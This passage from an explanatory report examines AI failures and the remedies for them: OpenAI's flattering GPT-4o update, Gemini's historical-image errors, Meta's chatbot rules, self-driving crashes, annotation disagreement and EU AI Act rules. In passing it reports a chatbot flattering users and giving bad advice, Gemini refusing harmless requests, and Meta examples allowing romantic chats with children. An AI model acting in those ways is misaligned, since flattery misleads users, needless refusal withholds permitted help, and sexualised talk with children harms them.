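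Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. The company weighed their impressions against the positive numbers and released the update, but later said that "this was the wrong call".

The decision to release is the easiest of OpenAI's choices to assess. The company could have kept the old version, which it restored a few days later, and users would not have encountered the new one. It was a judgement call, because competent people could reasonably have given more weight to a trial with real users than to a vague feeling among the staff. The lack of a release test for sycophancy is harder to defend, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time, its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour, and Sharma and colleagues had published ways of measuring it in 2023.

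The evidence that the thumbs-up signal was to blame is weaker. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". To test the signal's effect, it would have to train the same model without the new signal and compare the two. The experiments on preference data make the explanation plausible, since users often prefer answers that agree with them, but those experiments used other models and ratings. OpenAI also did not publish an estimate of how many people acted on the model's bad advice.

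In response, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an extra trial with volunteers. The first promise still depends on human judgement, because someone must decide how many uneasy testers are enough to stop a release.

### Google's images and Meta's chatbot standards

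In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of historical people with the wrong ethnicity, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

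Showing a range of people is defensible when a user asks for a picture of someone walking a dog, because the user has not said who the person is. When the request is for a German soldier in 1943, the historical setting narrows the options. Adopting the rule of showing a range of people was a judgement call, but applying it to requests like the second was a mistake, which Google corrected after people pointed it out. Dropping the rule altogether would have been an overcorrection, because without it image models tend to repeat whatever kind of person is most common in their training pictures.

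In Meta's case, the dispute is over whether the company made a judgement call or an error. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that gave written examples of what the company's chatbots could acceptably say, including romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that these examples were erroneous and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist.

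By Meta's account, the examples were a mistake. If so, several departments missed it, and the remedy is a better review. If the reviewers read the examples and accepted them, Meta needs to change who decides what is acceptable, or what those people aim for. The published document doesn't show which happened. It shows what Meta permitted, but not what its chatbots did as a result. To connect an example to a harmful conversation, an investigator would need to know whether Meta used that example in training or testing, and whether the chatbot would have answered differently without it.

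### Does human error move to the designers?

Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in IEEE Spectrum that with self-driving cars, "human errors in operation get replaced by human errors in coding". She is answering supporters of the technology, who often argue that removing the driver removes human error. Her examples include the Cruise bus crash and a 2022 crash in which a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because its software wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. She argues that coding errors are harder to deal with because they stay hidden until the right circumstances occur, and that companies will not test thoroughly enough without regulation.

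The bus crash fits her argument well, since the car had no driver and the error was in its software. Tempe fits only partly. Uber's designers made errors, but the probable cause was still a human error in operation, the operator's inattention. In Austin, the person who made the error was in another state answering questions, not in the car or writing its code. Automation had moved an operating decision to someone with less information about the scene than a driver would have had.

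Cruise's account of its recall includes a point that counts against part of the argument. Cruise points out that a company can correct an error in every car at once, as it did within two days. Human drivers have to learn the same lesson one at a time. But all of the roughly 300 systems covered by the recall also had the same fault. In the terms used for labels, a design error like this is shared, while drivers' lapses, such as misjudging a bus, are mostly independent. Waymo's experience also shows that a quick update to the whole fleet does not always solve the problem.

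Cummings's argument is about where human errors happen, so it doesn't show whether self-driving cars are safer overall. They could be much safer if they replace many drivers' errors with a few designers' errors, or they could be more dangerous. Finding out requires comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers on similar roads.

She also criticises the claim that human drivers cause 94% of crashes. NHTSA, which published the figure, described the driver's error as the last event in a chain and warned against treating it as the cause. The same warning applies to a designer's decision at the start of the chain.

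### What crash reports can count

These cases became known because someone died, broke the law in front of a camera, or embarrassed a large company. They show how failures can happen, but not how often. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database cover more cases, but they rely heavily on news coverage, so their totals rise when journalists report on AI failures more, as well as when systems fail more often. They also do not record how many times each system worked properly, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

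California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles to report every collision that causes damage or injury, so its records are less selective. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Reports*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to extract information from all the 2014–2026 reports they could collect. The most common type of collision, at 27%, was a vehicle running into the back of a stopped self-driving car. The model attributed 83% of the collisions to the other road user and 14% to the self-driving car.

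The manufacturer writes these reports itself, within ten days of the crash and under penalty of perjury. They seldom include enough information for a reader to check who was responsible.

| Detail | Share of reports without it |
|---|---|
| Self-driving car's speed | 76% |
| Other party's speed | 88% |
| Self-driving car's lane | 76% |
| Other party's lane | 78% |

Alam and colleagues' scoring system rated the evidence for blame as strong in 97% of cases. This probably reflects how clearly the reports assign responsibility more than how well they prove it. Accounts of how the vehicles were moving were inconsistent in 71% of cases, because of contradictions in the reports, errors in extracting the data or genuine ambiguity. The researchers warn that the reports are not ground truth and that the figures show reported blame, not the actual cause.

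The recorded cause of a rear-end collision can depend on the judgement of the person coding it. A driver who hits a stopped car from behind is usually legally at fault. But Cummings describes "phantom braking", in which a self-driving car brakes hard for no obvious reason. If another car then hits it from behind, one person could reasonably attribute the crash to the driver who was following too closely, and another to the software that braked. If the report omits both cars' speeds, they have little evidence for deciding between these causes.

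Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows what such counts can miss. According to the NTSB, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car never hit a pedestrian. Anyone counting causes would have found little wrong with the software. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times without hitting a pedestrian. Even if the software had been the same on every trip, that record would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate of such collisions was no higher than about one in 17,000 trips.

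A database could list the cause of the Tempe crash as a distracted operator, a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, a classification failure, poor safety management or weak regulation. The NTSB's findings support all five. If the database allows only one cause per crash, whoever fills it in has to choose, and if it allows several, they still need a rule for which to include. Having two people code the same reports separately would show how often the choice depends on the coder, just as having two annotators label the same comments does.

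## Tests of the proposed remedies

Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed remedies for every stage of an AI system's design, from the wording of its labels to the decision to release it. Nearly all existing tests of these remedies measure only labels or test scores. But a remedy can raise agreement between annotators without improving the model, and it can raise the model's test score without preventing harm. The best test would compare failures in similar deployed systems with and without the remedy.

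### Explicit criteria

If annotators disagree about whether a sentence is "persuasive", their labels do not show why. A team can replace the single label with several yes/no questions and a rule that turns the answers into a label. The team can then see which questions annotators answer differently.

*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) examined a scheme of this kind for sales documents. Experts divided selling points into three categories: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, and obligation and safety. They wrote three questions for each category, and five language models answered all nine questions about each of 4,699 sentences. The table shows four of the questions and counts only sentences for which at least one model answered yes.

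| Subject of the question | All five models said yes | Models split three to two |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived quality | 44.9% | 23.3% |
| Risk reduction | 35.3% | 27.8% |
| Brand reputation | 13.7% | 34.0% |
| Mandatory requirement | 20.1% | 38.2% |

The question about mandatory requirements left unclear whether the requirement had to come from a law, a contract or a practical need. Better wording could fix that, but the categories would still overlap. Of the 1,951 sentences that fit at least one category, 870 (44.6%) fit two or more, although the task allowed only one. This count is generous, because a single yes from one model was enough to put a sentence in a category. For example, a promise that software will free staff from routine work concerns both efficiency and job satisfaction. The team would have to decide which category takes priority or let annotators choose several.

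Five procurement experts then labelled 389 of the sentences. Among those that fit any category, the experts split between performance and user experience on 37.5%, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the other two pairs of categories. The models' results also showed the most overlap between performance and user experience, so a team could use models to find which categories people are most likely to confuse before paying them to label. Rair and colleagues had the experts choose a category directly because answering all nine questions would have taken much longer. They leave the effect of revised questions on a trained model to future work.

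Explicit questions can also change what the labels measure, as they did in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment with invented codes. A team can check for this by asking a separate group the original question about a few hundred items. If the two sets of labels differ, somebody still has to decide which one the system should follow.

### Discussion and adjudication

When annotators disagree, they can discuss the item, or a more senior person can choose the label, which is called adjudication. Both methods produce a single label, but not necessarily a more valid one.

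For *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), two lawyers labelled 447 paragraphs to help train software that finds internal deliberations, which American agencies may withhold from the public. They disagreed on 75 paragraphs, giving a kappa of 0.67. They resolved every disagreement through discussion, with one lawyer giving way on 60 paragraphs and the other on 15. Many of the disputed paragraphs came from "talking points" and similar notes for officials' public appearances, so a single decision about such notes could have settled many cases.

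If that decision was legally correct, the discussion removed many errors. If the more persuasive lawyer was wrong, the discussion led both lawyers to make the same error, which a model would learn instead of averaging out. The lawyers could agree perfectly afterwards in either case. A third lawyer who had not heard the discussion could label a sample to provide some evidence of which happened.

Some teams accept labels only when the annotators agree enough. For *PsyGUARD* (2024), a system that assesses suicide risk in counselling, the researchers returned any batch with a kappa below 0.6 and had the annotators revise it until it passed. All 27 batches had to meet this threshold, so their final scores show that the annotators could reach agreement, but not that they would have agreed independently. The rule also gave annotators who wanted to finish a batch a reason to adopt a colleague's answer.

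The evidence that adjudication can find errors is better. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first checked the answers section by section, and the language model GPT-5 also checked for errors. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

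The medical experts found errors in about 84% of these sections. Only GPT-5 had flagged an error in 389 of them. The experts rejected about 62 of GPT-5's 592 flags, so they must have confirmed at least about 327 of those 389. A data set based on the first round alone would have recorded all of those sections as correct. GPT-5 also missed about 173 of the sections in which the experts found errors, so it was not a substitute for people.

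The adjudicators had relevant expertise or published evidence to check against, so their labels are probably more valid than the first ones. The labels were still far from consistent. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time. But both called most sections wrong, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.05. Fact-checkers agreed with each other 67% of the time. The sections were unusually contentious, but teams send that kind to adjudicators. The experts also read the suspected errors before settling their answers, and some may have accepted a plausible suggestion, as annotators did in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

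The time spent on adjudication depends on which disagreements go to an adjudicator. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), which covers answers that require several steps of reasoning, sent an answer to adjudication if annotators disagreed about even one step, and 823 of 2,598 answers (31.7%) needed it. One stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, accepted a label if two of three annotators agreed on it, and only 4.2% of items went to a senior researcher. If each review took ten minutes, 2,598 answers would require 137 hours of review under the first rule and about 18 under the second. However, under the second rule, an error that two annotators missed would never reach a senior researcher.

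*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends publishing the original labels along with the adjudicated ones. This takes little effort and lets later users see which labels people changed. It would also let them calculate how often one annotator prevailed.

### Predicting each annotator

A team that considers disagreement between annotators legitimate can train a model to predict each annotator's answer. An ordinary model receives only the text and gives one score. An annotator-level model also receives a number identifying the annotator, so it can learn that one person objects to swearing and another to sarcasm.

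In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts how a particular annotator would rate a comment's toxicity. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280 annotators. The model combines a description of the text, a description of the annotator learned from that person's ratings, and the groups the annotator belongs to. It works much like software that predicts how a viewer will rate a film, except that nobody has rated the new comment yet, so the model must rely on how the person rated similar ones.

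On new comments, an ordinary model's predictions were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding only group information about the annotators, such as race and politics, reduced the error to 0.81. Adding information about each individual reduced it to 0.61, so most of the improvement came from individual differences. The gain was largest for groups that the ordinary model had predicted poorly. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

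*Jury learning* uses these predictions to classify a comment. A moderator specifies the makeup of a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men. The software draws 100 random juries that fit, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. It then takes the median of the 100 averages. The comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1, which stands for "slightly toxic".

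Suppose people in group A would rate a comment 0.6 and people in group B would rate it 2.0. Three quarters of the annotators belong to group A.

| Jury | Average rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 from group A, 3 from group B | (9 × 0.6 + 3 × 2.0) / 12 = 0.95 | Keep |
| 8 from group A, 4 from group B | (8 × 0.6 + 4 × 2.0) / 12 = 1.07 | Remove |
| 6 from group A, 6 from group B | (6 × 0.6 + 6 × 2.0) / 12 = 1.30 | Remove |

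The first jury mirrors the annotators, and most of its members would keep the comment. Replacing one juror reverses the decision, although eight of the twelve would still keep it, because the decision is based on an average, which reflects how strongly people object. A majority vote would not reflect this, and choosing between the two methods also requires judgement.

Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change that reverses a verdict. If p is the number of jurors from each group and p* the number after the change, it minimises

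Σ(p − p*)²

while keeping twelve jurors and moving the average across the threshold. In the example the answer is the second jury, with a total of 1² + 1² = 2. A moderator who sees that one seat decides the outcome knows that the comment is a close call.

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators, mostly from the chat service Discord, to see which juries people would choose, and analysed the choices of 16. On average, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original data. Switching from an ordinary classifier to these juries changed 13.6% of decisions, mainly on comments the annotators disagreed about. That figure probably overstates the effect of the juries' membership, because the switch also replaced one kind of model with another. Running the new model with a jury that mirrors the original annotators would separate the two effects.

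The study used a hypothetical platform, so it measured decisions, not harm to users. In October 2022 the researchers still hoped to try the system on Reddit and Discord, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022).

Someone must choose the jury, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a person who picks racist jurors will get a racist filter, and that a platform could blame the jury for its own policies. They answer that ordinary training also has a jury, made up of whoever did the labelling. In their data, that jury was 74% white. They want platforms to publish the jury's composition so that people can dispute it. This is a good argument for choosing the jury openly, but it does not settle who should choose it. The jurors also never see the comment. The software predicts what they would say, and they have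 no chance to correct a wrong prediction.

### Grouping annotators who agree

Some annotators label too few items for a model to learn their views, and many data sets include no information about who the annotators are. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group annotators by how much they agree. For each pair, they calculate Cohen's kappa on the items both people labelled, or a similar measure if an item can have several labels. The distance between two people is one minus their agreement. A standard algorithm then groups people who are close together, usually into three clusters. They train a model to predict each cluster's labels and take a majority vote of the predictions.

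In a set of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, one of the eleven annotators supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. Grouping the annotators into three clusters gave the models more examples to learn from than treating each annotator separately would have. Training three models also takes less computing than training eleven, and some of the methods train a single model with a separate output for each cluster.

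Ordinary majority-vote training came first on only three of the 40 data sets, which covered 18 languages. On hate speech, its average F1 was 61.2, compared with 73.9 for the best method that kept the annotators or clusters separate. F1 here is averaged over the categories, and a perfect score is 100.

Some of the gain probably comes from ordinary models that failed to learn. On posts in Mozambican Portuguese, 66% of which were neutral, the ordinary model scored 26.5. A program that always answered "neutral" would score

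(1/3) × 2 × 0.66 / (1 + 0.66) ≈ 0.265

which is the same result. The ordinary scores for Nigerian Pidgin and for English hate speech are also close to what a program would get by always giving the most common answer. Better training might have closed much of the gap without any clusters.

Belay and colleagues scored every method against majority-vote labels, so their results show how well a method predicts the majority, but not whether it preserves minority views. To test that, they would have to score each cluster's model on new labels from people in that cluster. The final vote can still discard a view held by only one cluster.

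### Giving the public a say

Keeping annotators' disagreements does not affect the choices that designers make later. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, asked members of the public about some of these choices. The prediction task, which concerned public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, was the same as in the earlier multiverse analysis. Visitors to a music research website read short explanations of up to eight decisions and chose among the options. Four decisions were about the model, such as whether it could use race and sex, and four were about how to test it.

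The researchers collected answers from 517 unpaid participants in 20 days. For each decision, fewer than 10% said they did not understand it, although many skipped questions. The researchers also trained all 16,352 possible models to compare the popular ones with the rest.

About half the participants chose to keep data on every racial group. The model they chose most often used all the available information and came close to the best attainable trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment. The test they chose most often covered the whole population without merging minorities into one group. Researchers often do worse than these participants, and Simson and colleagues cite a review of 59 studies of a well-known criminal justice data set, 53 of which had reduced race to two groups by merging or excluding people.

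The second most popular choice of groups was to keep only the data on white people. Some participants may have meant this, while others may have just ticked the first box on the list. Participants also split almost evenly between two definitions of fairness. One compares how many insured people the model correctly identifies in each group, and the other compares how often it is right when it predicts that someone is insured. A vote can show that the public is divided on this question, but a narrow majority is a weak reason to choose either definition.

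Nobody in this study depended on the model, and many participants lived outside the United States. People whose insurance was at stake might have chosen differently. The eight decisions also did not include whether to build the system at all, while the main objection of the welfare recipients and advocates whom Amsterdam consulted was to building one. A public consultation that offers only design options leaves the decision whether to build with the organisers.

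### Testing against several ground truths

A team can score the same model against labels from different sources. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths, and the adjudicated medical answers illustrate what a team can learn from this. The table gives GPT-5's error-detection scores on the 834 reviewed sections, calculated from Cecil and Freedman's counts.

| Who decides whether there is an error | Share of errors GPT-5 found | Share of GPT-5's flags that were right |
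|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 75% | 90% |
| Fact-checkers | 82% | 87% |

GPT-5 gave the same answers both times, so the difference comes entirely from the judges. It is small enough that a hospital could draw much the same conclusion from either row. The first-round labels would have given a very different result, because they would have counted as false alarms all 389 errors that only GPT-5 flagged. Comparing ground truths shows how much a score depends on the source of the labels, but not which source to trust. It also multiplies the cost of labelling the test, though not the cost of training the model.

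Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, propose measuring whose judgements a model's output most resembles. Their method summarises which topics an annotator tends to call toxic, so it can compare people who labelled different comments. It can also summarise a model, or the data scientist who built it, in the same way.

Clustering the 3,591 annotators behind the Wikipedia toxicity labels produced one group of 1,730 people and another of 900. The larger group often gave harsher ratings to disputes in which editors swore at each other over an article. The clusters were much more distinct than groups based on age, gender or education. On a scale where 1 means complete separation, they scored 0.37, while every demographic grouping scored below 0.02.

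Cambo and Gergle observed that models chosen in the usual way, by how well they matched the most common label, resembled few of the annotators. If half of a group prefers a room at 16 degrees and half at 24, a thermostat set to 20 suits nobody, and something similar may have happened here. But they based this observation on a two-dimensional map of much more complex data, and they warn against reading too much into such maps.

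One of the researchers also labelled 97 comments to find their own position. They had expected to be near the middle of the larger group but were close to its border with the smaller one. They realised that some comments quoted another editor's insults in order to complain about them, and that annotators could not see the original exchange. The exercise therefore uncovered a problem with the task as well as a difference in values. It is small enough for most teams to copy. Cambo and Gergle did not test whether the finding led to a better filter.

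### Datasheets and training

Other teams can use the results of such checks only if somebody records them. In a *datasheet*, the creators of a data set explain why they made it, how they collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. A *model card* does the same for a trained model. Cambo and Gergle note that the researchers who proposed datasheets discouraged filling them in automatically, because they wanted creators to think about their choices while writing.

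Creators often leave out the most useful parts of a data set's documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards, which describe data sets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models. Popular data sets tended to have more complete cards. The section on considerations for using the data, where creators can describe its biases and limitations, contained the least text.

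Complete documentation could have prevented some mistakes, such as the misleading tests on processed MRI scans. But people also have to act on what they read. Researchers have used the mushroom data for decades, although they could read about the doubtful labels in its documentation.

A datasheet can also describe a labelling scheme accurately without showing that it works. Rair and colleagues point out that readers may still not know whether different annotators can apply the categories consistently. Reporting how well annotators agree on each category, with a few disputed examples, would help. None of this evidence comes from comparing failures in systems built with and without datasheets.

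Training may make teams more likely to record disagreements. In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026), students at two universities labelled photographs of skin as showing no hair, some hair or a lot. Most of the 43 students surveyed recognised that personal interpretation affected the labels, and they rated the exercise above lectures for learning about bias. These are the students' own reports, and the study did not test whether they later built better systems.

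Many students also wanted clearer guidelines. Raumanns and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had not yet accepted disagreement as valuable, but the students may have been right. A guide could define "a lot" of hair as more than a quarter of the photograph, which would remove much of the disagreement without overriding anyone's values.

### Release rules

Even a well-documented system can fail unexpectedly. A staged release, in which a company or agency lets a small number of people use the system first, is meant to limit the harm from such failures. Amsterdam's pilot of its welfare model is the best evidence that it can, although the pilot still exposed real applicants to the model's errors.

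A small trial can easily miss a rare failure. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including an example, and a trial of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Somebody must also recognise the failure when it occurs, and OpenAI did not do so in its trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Since that episode, OpenAI has promised to treat worrying behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the behaviour is hard to measure. The episode is weak evidence for such a rule, because it shows that uneasy testers were right once but not how often they are uneasy about harmless updates. Suppose 5 of 100 updates are harmful, and testers object to 4 of these and to 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Blocking every update they object to would stop 4 harmful releases and delay 19 harmless ones. This is worthwhile if a harmful release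 is at least five times as bad as a delay. A company could estimate the real numbers by recording testers' objections before every release, including those it overrules, and checking later which were right.

### What European law will require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices compulsory for developers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and welfare. Developers' procedures for managing training and test data must cover design choices, the origin of the data, and preparation such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation. Developers must also state their assumptions, particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". They must look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, take steps against them, and identify gaps in the data.

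The duty to state assumptions fits cases like the American hospital software well. A developer subject to Article 10 would have to state that it used cost to represent medical need, and a reviewer could then ask whether patients with equal needs cost the same. Rotterdam would have had to explain what a caseworker's comment was supposed to measure.

Article 10 leaves most judgement calls to the developer. It does not specify how many annotators to use, how to combine their answers or whose view should prevail. It requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", which makes sense for a mistyped figure but gives little guidance on a label that reasonable people dispute. Researchers have tested many of the remedies for disagreement on comment filters such as Perspective, which are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

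These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.
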